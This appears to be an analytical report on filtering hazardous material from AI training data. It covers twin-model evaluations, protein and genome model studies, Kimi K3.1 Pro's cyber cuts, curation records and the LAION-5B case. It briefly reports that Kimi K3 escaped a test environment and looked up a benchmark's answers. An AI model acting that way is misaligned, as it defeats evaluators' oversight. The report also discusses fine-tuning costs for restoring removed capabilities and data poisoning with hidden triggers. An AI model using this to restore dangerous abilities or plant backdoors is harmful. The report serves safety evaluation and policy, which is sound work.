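The best evidence that a filter lowered an ability comes from comparing the filtered model with a second model of the same size, design and settings, trained for just as long on the unfiltered corpus. Without this comparison, a low score proves little, because the model may have been too small to learn the subject anyway.

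Companies rarely train a full-size twin, because it would double the cost of pretraining. Cost also limits researchers who work with far smaller models. Maiwald and colleagues trained 23 protein models, the largest with 3 billion parameters. Because of the expense, they trained each model only once and stopped after 150,000 steps, instead of the 500,000 used for the original models of this design. At the largest size, they trained only three of the five versions they trained at every other size.

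A developer can instead train pairs of small models and extrapolate, but small models may not show the effect at all. In Maiwald and colleagues' experiments, removing viral proteins from the training data had no detectable effect on how well models of up to 150 million parameters predicted the effects of viral mutations, but it had a clear effect at 650 million.

A developer can also use someone else's unfiltered model as the baseline, but this is risky because the two models differ in more than the filter. Maiwald and colleagues compared their own unfiltered models with published models of the same size and design. At 3 billion parameters, the loss on non-viral proteins differed by 0.125, probably in large part because the published model had trained for longer. The filter itself raised the loss on viral proteins by 0.173. A borrowed baseline could therefore show a gap about 70% as large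 as the filter's effect even without a filter. The gap also depends on the test, as the two baselines agreed closely on mutations.

Developers can also pretrain one model, then run the later stages of training twice, once with the sensitive material and once without it. This takes much less compute than two full runs, but it can't measure the effect of removing the material from the main web corpus.

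If no comparison model is available, a developer can still test against a fixed threshold, such as random guessing or the performance of human experts. This shows whether the finished model is dangerous by that standard, but not whether the filter contributed to the result.

Developers often report that filtering caused "no significant loss" in nearby abilities, but a small or noisy test can miss a real decline. It is more convincing to state in advance how much decline would be acceptable and then show that the actual decline is smaller. Maiwald and colleagues did this with 3,000 non-viral proteins. They set a margin of 0.02 in the models' loss, and the measured changes stayed within 0.008 at every model size.

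### Removing viral proteins from protein models

A protein is a chain of amino acids, and a protein language model learns to predict hidden amino acids much as a text model learns to predict words. Biologists use these models to study how proteins work and design new ones, but the models could also help someone design a more dangerous virus. Developers usually publish the weights, so they have relied on filtering the training data as a safeguard. The developers of ESM3-open, for example, left out a large set of viral proteins.

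The UK AI Security Institute published its study of this safeguard in October 2026. Maiwald and colleagues trained models of an earlier design, ESM-2, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, on a public database of about 50 million protein sequences. Their narrowest filter removed only proteins from viruses that infect people (0.11% of the entries). A wider one removed all viral proteins (0.88%), and the widest also removed similar proteins from other organisms (4.8%). At each size, they also trained an otherwise identical model on the unfiltered data.

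The researchers used three tests. The simplest measured the model's loss when it predicted a hidden amino acid. In the second, the model ranked mutations of a protein by how well the protein would work with each one, and the researchers compared the ranking with laboratory measurements. The score is a correlation, where 1 means the rankings match perfectly and 0 means they are unrelated. In the third, a simple statistical model used the protein model's internal activity to predict which distant parts of the chain touch when the protein folds.

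The table shows the effect of removing all viral proteins. The last column gives the cost of the computing needed to bring the loss back to the unfiltered level, starting from the widest filter and assuming $4 per chip-hour.

| Model size (parameters) | Extra loss on viral proteins | Change in mutation score, viral proteins | Cost to restore the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 million | 0.006 | +0.001 | under $1 |
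| 35 million | 0.019 | −0.002 | under $1 |
| 150 million | 0.074 | −0.019 | about $1 |
| 650 million | 0.125 | −0.068 | about $15 |
| 3 billion | 0.173 | −0.124 | $47–79 |

An extra loss of 0.173 means the model typically gives the correct amino acid about 16% less probability than its twin does. The first three changes in the mutation score are too small to tell apart from chance.

The effect grew with model size because the unfiltered models improved faster on viral proteins. Between the smallest and largest models, the mutation score on viral proteins rose by 0.196 without filtering and by only 0.071 with it. On non-viral proteins, it rose by about 0.23 with or without filtering. The contact test gave similar results. At 3 billion parameters, filtering lowered precision by 2.8 percentage points on viral proteins and raised it by 0.6 points on others.

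At 650 million parameters, the widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest and had about 1.6 times the effect, but performance on non-viral proteins hardly changed. For text, by contrast, Anthropic expected a broad filter to remove a lot of useful biology.

However, averages over all viruses hide an important weakness. One family, the retroviruses, accounted for more than three quarters of the extra loss in the largest model. In the 650-million-parameter model, proteins from pathogens on official control lists accounted for only about 5%. Filtering can only remove an ability that the model would otherwise have had, and the unfiltered models were best at retroviruses. ESM-2 models are relatively weak on viral proteins, so filtering might have a larger effect on a design that handles them better, but the study can't establish how large.

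The researchers then fine-tuned the filtered models on the viral proteins that the filter had removed, which closed the gap at every model size. Closing the gap in loss at 3 billion parameters took the most compute, 12 to 20 chip-hours. Restoring the mutation score at that size cost less, roughly $16 to $23 at the same price per chip-hour. The models got slightly worse at non-viral proteins, but the decline was about a tenth of the gap that the training had closed.

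Maiwald and colleagues had expected larger models to need fewer examples to catch up. Larger models did learn faster from each example, but they also had a wider gap to close, which outweighed the faster learning, so the cost of catching up rose with model size. The team thinks this cost could become a real obstacle for much larger models, but even a hundredfold increase would bring it to only about $8,000.

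The filtered models also recovered part of the lost mutation score from further training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which no virus filter would remove. A developer that tests durability only with the removed data would miss this recovery.

The study had one training run per model, so the differences between models of neighboring sizes are less certain than the overall trend. It also tested only one design and one kind of attack, and more efficient attacks may exist. None of the three tests measures whether a model could help someone cause harm, and there is not yet an accepted way to translate these scores into biological risk.

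### Genome models and a borrowed baseline

*Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Boyi Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) had earlier found a similar weakness in Evo 2, the DNA model whose developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect complex organisms. The paper introduced BioRiskEval, a set of tests that measure how well such models predict the genomes of human viruses, rank mutations, and predict how deadly an influenza strain is to mice.

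After further training on related species, the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 predicted the genomes of a held-out viral species about as well as harmless DNA from its original training. The extra training took 0.72 chip-hours, or about $3 at the price Maiwald and colleagues assumed. Training on one genus, the classification level above species, helped much less with another. In one case the model improved but still did worse than on harmless DNA, and in another it did not improve significantly.

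Evo 2's mutation score rose from 0.034 to 0.164 after 28.9 chip-hours, about $116 at the same price. That is close to the score of ESM-2, which Wei and colleagues used as a substitute baseline because Evo 2 has no unfiltered version. ESM-2 is a fair indication of what a model trained on viruses can do, but it works on proteins rather than DNA, so the comparison can't show how much of Evo 2's low starting score came from filtering.

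Some of the recovery required no further training. Wei and colleagues fitted a simple statistical model to Evo 2's internal activations, using a small number of laboratory measurements, and reached a mutation score of 0.159 from the weights as released. The same approach gave a correlation of 0.46 with the deadliness of influenza strains. The network evidently contained some of the relevant information, even though its ordinary output didn't show it.

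For both results, the researchers also tested Llama 3.1 8B, a text model never trained on DNA sequences. Evo 2 scored 53% higher on mutations and 77% higher on influenza, which implies scores of roughly 0.10 and 0.26 for Llama. A sizable part of Evo 2's apparent knowledge therefore came from the measurements used to fit the statistical model, or from surface features of the sequences. Wei and colleagues describe the correlations as modest and don't claim that Evo 2 is a real-world threat. The influenza test also used only 369 examples, all from one type of virus.

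### Why the protection lasted longer in language models

In *Deep Ignorance*, filtered language models still trailed the unfiltered one after 300 million tokens of further training, whereas the filtered protein models caught up completely. The amount of compute doesn't explain the difference, because both attacks used little.

Access to the missing data is also part of the explanation. Viral sequences are in public databases, already labeled by species, so Maiwald and colleagues could give the filtered models everything the filter had removed. They therefore leave the cost of finding the sequences out of their estimate, and they warn that this may not be fair for other kinds of data. They withheld their models, filtered data and fine-tuning code, but the sequences remain public.

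Useful text about biological threats is harder to assemble, and the attack in *Deep Ignorance* supplied only a fraction of what filtering had removed. The strong filter removed about 8% of the web documents, or roughly 40 billion tokens if they were of average length. Even if only a ninth of those tokens were about threats, the attack's 300 million tokens would be less than a tenth of that amount.

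The subject matter probably plays a part as well. Viral proteins obey the same chemistry as all others, so training on the rest of biology teaches a model much of what applies to them. In the larger models, filtering harmed predictions of a viral protein's stability less than predictions of how well it functions, which fits this explanation. Facts about a particular pathogen are harder to work out from general knowledge.

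Some of the gap may come from how the studies measured recovery, since *Deep Ignorance* used exam questions and the protein study used the loss and the mutation score. No study has yet given a text model and a biological model the same share of the missing data and measured recovery in the same way.

These findings support controlling biological data at its source, as Bloomfield and colleagues propose. At 650 million parameters, filtering mostly affected the virus families that Maiwald and colleagues had removed, which suggests that models can't easily infer a missing family from the others. But Wei and colleagues' results show that the restriction has to be broad. Withholding a whole genus or family would leave a larger gap to fill than withholding a single species, which achieves little if its close relatives are freely available.

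### Claude Opus 4: testing the model but not the filter

Outsiders know much less about filtering in the largest language models. Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 reports extensive CBRN testing, mostly for biological risks. Anthropic ran trials to measure how much the models helped people plan to acquire a biological weapon, had experts probe the models by hand, and tested the models' knowledge of virology and their ability to evade screening of DNA orders. It could not rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous enough for its policy to require stronger safeguards, known as AI Safety Level 3, and released the model with them.

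In the same card, Anthropic says far less about filtering the training data. It lists "several data cleaning and filtering methods", including "deduplication and classification", but doesn't name the content that the classifiers looked for, so readers can't tell from that sentence whether it filtered out weapons material. Even if it did, the CBRN tests couldn't show whether filtering had helped, because they included no matching model trained on unfiltered data. The tests did address what mattered for the release, which was whether the finished model needed more protection.

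Chen and colleagues' experiment, which Anthropic published in the same year, did compare otherwise identical models trained on filtered and unfiltered data, but even the models trained on unfiltered data knew little about weapons. Anthropic thus has a controlled test on weak models and an uncontrolled one on a strong model, and neither shows what filtering does to a model as capable as Opus 4.

### Kimi K3.1 Pro: a comparison on a large model

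Moonshot came closer to a controlled test at full scale with Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it built on Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) reports that the model's skill at exploiting software flaws rose steadily with more post-training, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the skill to security content in the mid-training data and security tasks in reinforcement learning.

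Moonshot removed both before the open release. It measured the effect on its own benchmark, which tests whether a model can turn recently disclosed flaws in real software into working attacks.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open-weight model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

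*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) gives scores for the model's predecessor, K3, and for a rival. Without the cuts, the score would have risen by 57.2 points from K3 to K3.1 Pro. With them, it rose by 47.7, so the cuts removed about a sixth of the gain. They also doubled the share of tasks that the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. For an attacker's purposes, the model still succeeds on 81% of the tasks.

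Moonshot told reporters that it did not want to release open weights that "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to a statement quoted by The Indian Express. It was not trying to remove all of the model's cyber knowledge. By that standard, the right comparison is with models that people can already get. The released K3.1 Pro scored below DeepSeek's open-weight model on this benchmark, while the version without the cuts would have scored above it. Moonshot also argued that K3.1 Pro remained behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. This argument is weaker because the companies that run closed models can still refuse requests or block users.

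The evidence on neighboring abilities is incomplete. K3.1 Pro is still strong at coding, scoring 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%. But neither Constantin nor Maier gives a coding score for the version without the cuts, which would be needed to measure how much the cuts reduced coding ability.

They don't mention any test of further training either. Judging by the protein results, someone with the skill to fine-tune a model of this size might recover the missing 9.5 points fairly easily, because descriptions of software flaws are public and plentiful and the released model already solves most of the tasks. The computing would cost far more than it did for a protein model, though.

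Outsiders can test a released model, but they can't reconstruct its unreleased twin. CAISI, the US government's AI testing center at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, measured Kimi K3 at 32% on ExploitBench, another hacking test. Moonshot's figure for the same model was 33.3%, but the benchmarks differ, so the similarity is a coincidence. CAISI could also run ExploitBench on K3.1 Pro to learn how dangerous it is, but it would need that twin from Moonshot to learn how much the data cuts contributed.

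### What search tools do to a model's ignorance

All of these scores apply to a model with a fixed set of materials. In *Deep Ignorance*, putting the right abstract in the prompt closed most of the gap the filter had left, and a search tool could do much the same. Some protein models similarly look up related sequences in a database whenever they answer a question. Maiwald and colleagues suspect that filtering would be less effective for these models, but didn't test any.

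A search tool doesn't restore everything. *Deep Ignorance* gave the model the right abstract, but a model using a search tool has to know what to look for, recognize a reliable source and combine it with others, and a filtered model may be worse at all of this. Developers can measure how much worse by running both twins with and without the tool.

Suppose the unfiltered model answers 70% of a set of hard questions from memory and 80% with search, while the filtered model answers 40% from memory and 76% with search. The filter lowers the score by 30 points for someone who uses the model offline, but by only 4 points for someone who connects it to the web. If a developer published only the scores from memory, readers would greatly overestimate the protection. The developer of an open-weight model should give more weight to the scores with search, since whoever runs the model chooses its tools.

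Search also makes the test easier to spoil. Constantin recalls that Kimi K3 escaped from a test environment in August 2026 and found a benchmark's answers online. On another benchmark, Moonshot gave a score of zero to runs where rival models had looked up the reference answers. A filtered model that finds the answer key will seem to have an ability it lacks, so testers need to block the answers without blocking the ordinary sources a real user could reach.

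### A checklist of tests

| Test | What a pass allows the developer to say |
|---|---|
| Target ability, compared with a full-size unfiltered twin | "The filter lowered this ability by this amount." |
| Target ability, compared with smaller twins | "The filter worked at these sizes, and we expect a similar or larger effect at full size." |
| Target ability, compared with another developer's unfiltered model | "Our model is weaker than that one." The cause could be something other than the filter. |
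| Target ability, compared with a fixed threshold | "The model, as tested, falls below this level of danger." |
| Neighboring abilities, with the acceptable loss set in advance | "Any loss in these subjects is smaller than this margin." |
| Further training, with a stated budget and dataset | "Someone with this data and this much computing did not close the gap." It says nothing about someone with better data. |
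| Statistical models fitted to the internal activations | "This method did not find the ability hidden in the model." |
| Both twins with search tools and relevant documents | "The gap remains for people who connect the model to these sources." |

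## Recording what was removed and why

A developer that runs these tests learns how its filter affected the model, but everyone else depends on what the developer writes down. A good curation record lets outsiders work out what material was excluded from training and how much useful text was removed along with it.

### From datasheets to curation records

Dataset makers can build on *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru et al., 2018), which proposed that every dataset come with a document like the datasheets supplied with electronic components. The document is a list of questions for the makers to answer. Partnership on AI, a nonprofit that brings together AI companies and civil society groups, repeats several of these questions in *Data Curation*, part of its documentation guide. The repeated questions ask how the makers collected the data and validated their method, whether they cleaned or labeled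 the data, whether they kept the raw version, and which errors they know about.

Most of these questions concern what a dataset contains, but with a safety filter, the missing material matters just as much. Partnership on AI asks which items the team filtered out, why, and what proportion of the raw data they made up. It lists exclusions and thresholds among the judgment calls a team should document. It also asks for a link to the documentation of any model that predicted the labels, a request that now applies to many safety filters.

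The proportion of data removed is hard to interpret by itself, because a developer that removed 1% of its corpus may have caught nearly all of the harmful documents or hardly any. Readers also need the filter's measured error rates and the results of tests on the trained model.

### A specimen record

Suppose a developer removes instructions for making chemical weapons from a corpus of 2 billion documents. A small company wants to use a model trained on the remaining documents to build a chemistry tutor for schools that teach in English and Spanish. The record below and all its figures are fictional.

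| Line | Entry | What the tutoring company learns |
|---|---|---|
| Sources | Public web crawl up to January 2026 (1.7 billion documents), licensed journals (100 million), code (200 million) | The model has read research chemistry as well as web pages. |
| Category and definition | Removed: steps, quantities or equipment for making any agent that the Chemical Weapons Convention bans. Kept: history, medical treatment, industrial safety | A lesson on gas in the First World War should still work. |
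| Filter and threshold | A list of 1,900 English and Spanish terms. A classifier reads every document with two or more terms and removes it if the score is above 0.3 | Instructions in plain words may have stayed in, because the classifier never read them. |
| Share removed | The list flagged 60 million documents (3%), and the classifier removed 9 million of them (0.45% of the corpus) | The model lost little text overall. |
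| Errors on a checked sample | Readers found 620 harmful documents among 1,000 that the filter removed, 20 among 2,000 that the classifier cleared, and none among 10,000 that the list did not flag | Precision is 62% and recall is between 84% and 92%. About 3.4 million harmless documents are missing. |
| Languages | The filter removed 0.56% of English documents, 0.20% of Spanish ones and 0.07% of the rest | The filter may miss more in Spanish, so the company should test Spanish prompts itself. |
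| Subjects and groups | The filter removed 14% of pages on pesticide safety and 22% of pages that mention Halabja, the Kurdish town that Iraqi forces attacked with gas in 1988 | The tutor may need extra material on farm safety and Kurdish history. |
| Replacement data | 6 million pages of school and university chemistry | Ordinary chemistry had some protection from the cuts. |
| Tests of the trained model | Two models with 3 billion parameters. Weapons-related exam: 31% with the filter, 44% without (guessing scores 25%). General chemistry: 61% and 62%. Weapons-related exam with relevant pages in the prompt: 58% and 60% | The filter will do little if the tutor can search the web. Nobody has measured its effect at full size. |
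| Date, version and coverage | Filter 2.1, run in March 2026 on the pretraining data for model 4.0. Later training data did not go through it | The record doesn't cover model 4.1, or anything that model 4.0 learned after pretraining. |

The errors take the most work to measure. Precision is the easier part. Since 62% of the sampled removals were harmful, about 5.58 million of the 9 million removed documents were too. For recall, the developer also has to estimate how many harmful documents the filter missed, and these could be in two places:

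- The classifier cleared 51 million documents. Readers found 20 harmful ones in a sample of 2,000, or 1%, which implies about 510,000 misses.
- The list did not flag the other 1.94 billion. Readers found nothing in a sample of 10,000, but that doesn't prove that nothing is there. If a share *p* of these documents is harmful, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, or 0.03% here. So there could be up to about 582,000 misses.

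If the unflagged documents contain no misses, recall is 5.58 ÷ (5.58 + 0.51), or 92%. If they contain 582,000, recall is 5.58 ÷ (5.58 + 0.51 + 0.58), or 84%. Both calculations treat the first two samples as exact, so a careful record would give a slightly wider range. If the developer checked 100,000 unflagged documents and again found no misses, the lower figure would rise to about 91%, but at a minute per document this would take one reader most of a year.

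### What 55 technical reports disclosed

Few developers publish anything close to this. Stranisci and Hardmeier, who tested seven filters and found that the filters remove different material, also surveyed 55 technical reports on English-language models. They searched each report for words such as "filter", "toxic" and "bias" and sorted what they found into eight strategies. Six of these rely on trusted sources, links that people recommended, quality classifiers, toxicity classifiers, word lists or blocked addresses.

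Another strategy is to involve people directly. The developers of BLOOM, a multilingual model, held hackathons where language communities chose websites to crawl. The last strategy is to follow a safety policy, which leaves the developers to assess their own work. Google's Gemini report, for example, states that the team removed harmful content "based on our policies".

The survey lists ten model families whose reports did not mention filtering for harm, including Claude, DeepSeek-V3, Grok-2, Mixtral and Amazon's Nova. It also lists GPT-4, which is debatable because OpenAI's system card for that model describes filtering out erotic text.

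Stranisci and Hardmeier found that developers became more open about filtering, then less so. Developers of early models such as BERT paid little attention to harmful content. After a widely read 2021 critique of large language models by Emily Bender and colleagues, more developers built specific filters and published them. Google released its C4 corpus in filtered and unfiltered versions, so others could see exactly what the filter had removed. More recently, developers have followed templates like the datasheet but filled them with generic descriptions. The report on Gemma, Google's open-weight model family, has one paragraph on filtering, which mentions "heuristics and model-based classifiers" without naming the kinds of harm or the amount removed. Stranisci and Hardmeier link the decline in openness to developers' growing reliance on safeguards added after pretraining.

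The reports in the survey date from 2024 or earlier, and most of its search terms concern abuse and bias rather than weapons. *Deep Ignorance* covers newer models and reaches a similar conclusion. It found that several leading developers, including OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic, had mentioned filtering pretraining data for harmful content, but none specified "what data was filtered, how it was filtered, how much was filtered" or explained how it had judged the result.

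OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025, is typical. It says OpenAI filtered harmful content out of its training data, especially hazardous biosecurity knowledge, by reusing the CBRN filters it had built for GPT-4o. The GPT-4o card lists categories but gives no threshold, share of data removed or error rate.

### Fuller and thinner records

Dolma, the corpus the Allen Institute for AI built for its OLMo language models, shows how useful a fuller record can be. Because its developers published the corpus and the code for its toxicity filter, Stranisci and Hardmeier could test Dolma's FastText classifier and measure its uneven effect on men and women. They could not run Gemini's filter because Google had not released it. Dolma's developers had also tested their classifier on different English dialects, which Stranisci and Hardmeier describe as a notable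 exception in a field that rarely checks how filters affect particular groups.

*Deep Ignorance* comes closest to the specimen. It gives the filter's thresholds, the shares removed and the measured errors, and lists 18 released models with the filter used at each stage. A reader can use that list to choose between filters. For example, one version ran the classifier on flagged documents in both training stages, so it removed fewer documents than the strong filter, but its model did almost as badly on the biothreat questions. It scored 35.3% on multiple choice and 25.7% when answers were scored one at a time, compared with 35.4% and 24.4% for the strong filter. Its average on four general tests was about two points higher, so someone building an ordinary chatbot might reasonably prefer it.

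The *Beam Model Technical Report* documents some of its data filtering fully and some only briefly. Reflection, the company that built the open-weight Beam model in 2026, gives detailed figures for its quality filters. After removing duplicates, it had about 47 trillion tokens of English web text. Rules based on features such as document length removed 68.3% of that, and a classifier removed 55.0% of the remainder, leaving 6.7 trillion. For scanned documents, Reflection built a detector for pages where the text-recognition model had got stuck repeating itself. The detector had 89.5% precision and 92.0% recall, and it wrongly flagged only 0.06% of clean pages.

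Safety filtering, by contrast, gets one paragraph without figures. The table compares the two with the filter in *Deep Ignorance*.

| Line of the record | Biothreat filter | Beam's quality filters | Beam's safety filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sources | Yes | Partly (outside suppliers unnamed) | Partly (outside suppliers unnamed) |
| Category and definition | Yes | Partly | Categories named but not defined |
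| Filter and threshold | Yes | Partly | No |
| Share removed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Measured errors | Yes, except for recall on web pages | Yes | No |
| Languages and groups affected | No | No | No |
| Effect on a trained model | Yes | Yes, on smaller models | No |

Reflection could have measured its safety filter in the same way. Stuck pages, like harmful documents, are rare, so a random sample would have contained too few to measure recall. The team instead sampled more of the pages likely to be stuck, then gave them less weight in the final figures to correct for this. Reflection also recorded which source document every stretch of training text came from, and a separate program checked these links before training began. It evidently has the tools to document what it removed for safety.

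Readers have to infer what the filter covered. Reflection left detection tailored to individual harms for later, so Beam's corpus probably did not go through a filter for weapons knowledge. Beam scored 52% on the text questions of a virology troubleshooting test, where human experts scored 21.1%. With a curation record, a downstream developer would know whether Reflection had tried to reduce that ability in pretraining.

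### What the transparency index measures

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Thirty-four of these concern what goes into a model, mainly data and computing. The average company earned 9.2 of those 34 points, and at least half earned six or fewer. IBM earned all 34, while OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI earned at most three each, and Midjourney and Mistral earned none.

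Only three indicators cover data processing. A company gets one point each for disclosing which methods it used, what each was for and how it carried them out. It could get all three points without disclosing how much a safety filter removed or how often the filter made mistakes. The indicators on safeguards don't cover this either, because they apply only to safeguards added after pretraining. One stricter indicator requires enough detail for outsiders to recreate the training data, but it applies to the corpus as a whole.

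*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), a summary by Stanford CRFM, which hosts the index, reports that companies also cooperated less. In 2024, 74% of the companies the team contacted agreed to submit reports on their own practices, compared with only 30% in 2025. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI Is on the Decline* notes that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4, its flagship model.

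Developers that release a model's weights aren't always open about its data. The five open-weight developers scored higher on average than the eight others, but three of them, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, ranked in the bottom half. Companies that sell mainly to other businesses earned about five times as many points on data and computing as the rest. Business customers may be asking for this information, or publishing it may harm these companies less.

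### Why developers keep the details private

Developers often cite competition as a reason to withhold information. For 27 of the 100 indicators, Anthropic said it withholds the information "to protect competitive advantages and intellectual property". The concern is legitimate for quality filters. Reflection compared its own quality classifier with a widely used public one and found that a model trained on the public classifier's choices would need 35% more computing, on average, to predict general web text equally well. A rival would therefore gain a lot from a copy of Reflection's classifier. Reflection kept the classifier private but still published how much text its quality filters removed and how well the classifier agreed with human and AI judgments.

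Safety filters give rivals less to copy, since knowing that a filter removed 0.45% of a corpus doesn't help a competitor build a better chatbot. Google has objected to disclosing computing figures on the grounds that rivals could combine several harmless-looking numbers to work out a company's methods. The same objection could apply to a detailed breakdown of removals by subject, which might reveal the mix of data in the corpus. Publishing rounded figures or broad bands would largely prevent this.

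Companies also fear copyright claims, and a complete list of sources could help rights holders sue. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle one such case, *Bartz v. Anthropic*. The lines about a weapons filter carry much less of this risk, because they describe categories and error rates rather than books. A developer could publish those lines and keep the detailed source list for regulators.

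But courts can also order companies to hand over records they never published. Partnership on AI warns that documentation of how a team made its decisions could be discoverable in a lawsuit, meaning the other side could demand to see it. Publishing only part of a record doesn't remove this risk, so companies have a reason not to write the record at all. Partnership on AI calls for research into how to preserve companies' incentive to share information that benefits the public. It also notes that a clear account of a dataset's intended use may limit a company's liability when someone else misuses the dataset.

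The best reason for secrecy is that the record could help people find hazardous material, but this applies only to part of it. An attacker could train on the removed documents, and a list of their web addresses would be nearly as useful. A full list of search terms might also point people toward dangerous subjects. Publishing the share of data removed and the error rates would not create these risks.

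*Deep Ignorance* released its code and models and printed a random 100 of its filter's 6,178 terms, but withheld the documents that the filter removed. Withholding them gives limited protection, because a determined reader could use the prompts in the paper to build a similar filter and run it on the same public web corpus. The expert-sorted papers behind the filter are better protected, since researchers have to apply for access to them. Companies that train on private data could protect their removed documents more effectively.

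Google objects to disclosing its training data because the information could help attackers poison it, and Souly and colleagues showed that poisoning can take as few as 250 documents. An attacker who knows a developer's sources can choose where to plant poisoned documents, and one who also knows a filter's exact terms and threshold can write text that passes it. Developers therefore have a good reason to withhold the word list, and perhaps the threshold, of a filter they will use again. *Deep Ignorance* could publish its threshold at little risk because it had already filtered its corpus. The objection is weaker for sources, because many developers already name Common Crawl, and it doesn't apply to error rates.

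According to Partnership on AI, data cleaning can also be hard to describe accurately because it can involve many layers, and publishing details about the people who label the data may invade their privacy. Developers can instead report totals for the whole pipeline and describe labelers as a group.

If a developer publishes only totals, outsiders still have to take its word. An auditor with access to the removed documents could check part of the record without making any of them public. In the specimen, an auditor would need about two working days to draw a new sample of 1,000 removed documents and judge each against the written definition.

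## What users and investigators cannot do without the record

Outsiders need a curation record to anticipate which harms a model can produce, choose suitable safeguards, trace a harm to its cause, and establish who is responsible for it and what would put it right. Testing how the model behaves, which skeptics say is all users need to do, can replace much of the record before a product goes on sale, but far less of it after someone has been harmed.

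### Anticipating harms

A company that builds on a model can learn a lot from testing alone. The chemistry tutoring company in the specimen record could send the model thousands of questions that pupils might ask, along with some attempts to get weapons instructions, and read the answers. For harms the company thinks of in advance, the results are better evidence than the record, because a model can produce harmful output even when the filter worked as described. Friedrich and colleagues removed every flagged image from their image model's training data, and the model still produced unsafe pictures. A company that could have only the tests or the record should choose the tests.

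However, a clean test result doesn't rule out harmful answers. Suppose the company sends 3,000 prompts and sees no harmful answer. By the 3/*n* rule that bounded the missed documents in the specimen, the true rate could still be one in a thousand, or up to 200 harmful answers a day if pupils ask 200,000 questions daily. The bound also holds only if the pupils' questions resemble the test prompts. A company that tests only in English doesn't learn how the model answers in Spanish, and without a breakdown of the filter's removals by language, it has no particular reason to suspect a problem there.

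Testing can miss some harms almost completely. The models that Souly and colleagues poisoned wrote normally until a prompt contained the trigger phrase, which a tester would have to guess. A curation record wouldn't contain the phrase, but it would show how much of the data came from outside contractors or unvetted websites, so a cautious buyer could see which models need a closer look.

### Choosing safeguards to fit

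Two models can refuse the same thousand prompts for different reasons. One may never have learned the material, while the other learned it and was later trained to refuse. The experiments in *Deep Ignorance* suggest that a company should protect them differently.

| What the company plans to do | If the model never learned the material | If the model knows it but refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tune the model on its own lessons | The protection should last, unless the lessons cover the missing subject | Refusals may weaken, so the company should test again and filter the answers |
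| Connect the model to web search | The model can use whatever it finds, so the company should screen the search results | Refusals may still work, but the company should test them with search switched on |
| Let anyone type any prompt | Jailbreaks bring out little | Jailbreaks may work, so the company should filter the prompts too |

The company could find out which kind of model it has by fine-tuning a copy on harmless text and testing it before and after. That takes money and access to the model, and every other company that builds on the same model would have to repeat the experiment. The developer can answer the question once for everyone by listing the subjects it removed before pretraining.

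Some evidence suggests that people who build products want this information. *AI Data Transparency* (Worth, Snaith and colleagues, 2024) cites a Microsoft study of designers who work with pretrained models, which found that they lacked the information about training data they needed to use the models responsibly.

Testing is even less useful to a company choosing an image generator for a photo app. The company would want to know whether the developer trained the model on both adult sexual content and photographs of children, since the model might then combine them. It can't lawfully find out by prompting the model for abuse images.

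### Tracing a harm: LAION-5B and Stable Diffusion

Users of Stable Diffusion did produce such images, and investigators could examine its training data. Stability AI had trained the model on images from LAION-5B, a public index with more than five billion entries. In December 2023, researchers at the Stanford Internet Observatory, including its chief technologist, David Thiel, reported that over 3,200 entries in the index pointed to suspected CSAM. Outside child-protection experts confirmed about 1,000 of them, so accounts give different totals.

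The researchers didn't need permission from LAION or Stability AI. LAION had published a classifier's estimate of how likely each image was to be unsafe, so the researchers could start with the images rated most likely to be unsafe and check them against databases of known abuse images. Their count is probably too low, because hash matching misses images that aren't in those databases and many of the images' web addresses had stopped working.

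LAION took the index offline within days, but nobody could take back the models. Stability AI had released the weights more than a year earlier, and users had been copying and modifying them since. In August 2024 the company Runway deleted its official copy of version 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, but other people had already uploaded copies.

Later versions of the model did little to solve the problem. Version 2.0 came out in November 2022, a year before the Stanford findings. Its adult-content filter probably removed many of the abuse images too, and people used this version far less for explicit content. But Stability AI loosened the filter in the next version, and anyone who wanted explicit pictures could keep using an earlier one.

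LAION released a cleaned index, Re-LAION-5B, in August 2024, after comparing the old index with lists of addresses and hashes from child-protection organizations. LAION reported removing 2,236 links, including the roughly 1,000 that the experts had confirmed. Developers who had kept the old index could compare the two and delete whatever LAION had removed. The cleaned index does not change models that developers had already trained on the old one.

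According to Worth and colleagues, the Stanford researchers complained that poor documentation made it hard to tell which other models had used LAION-5B, how their developers had used it, and whether the same risk would recur. No one could lawfully test the suspect models instead.

Finding the images in the training data also doesn't prove they caused the output. Worth and colleagues write that the model's ability to generate CSAM "stemmed from" the dataset, but they don't cite an experiment showing this. The suspected images made up only about one in 1.8 million entries. The model could also have combined adult content with ordinary photographs of children, and LAION-5B contained many examples of both. No one can lawfully run the experiment that would distinguish between the two explanations.

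The uncertainty matters because deleting the abuse images solves the problem only if the model learned from them. An investigator with a record that covered only illegal images therefore could not judge whether a later version was safer.

LAION's openness also led to a scandal that companies with private data avoided. Nobody outside those companies could run the same search on their image collections, so nobody knows whether they held more of this material or less. A developer that followed the case could reasonably decide that publishing an index is a liability. But because outsiders had found the problem, child-protection organizations helped LAION, which made the cleaned index possible.

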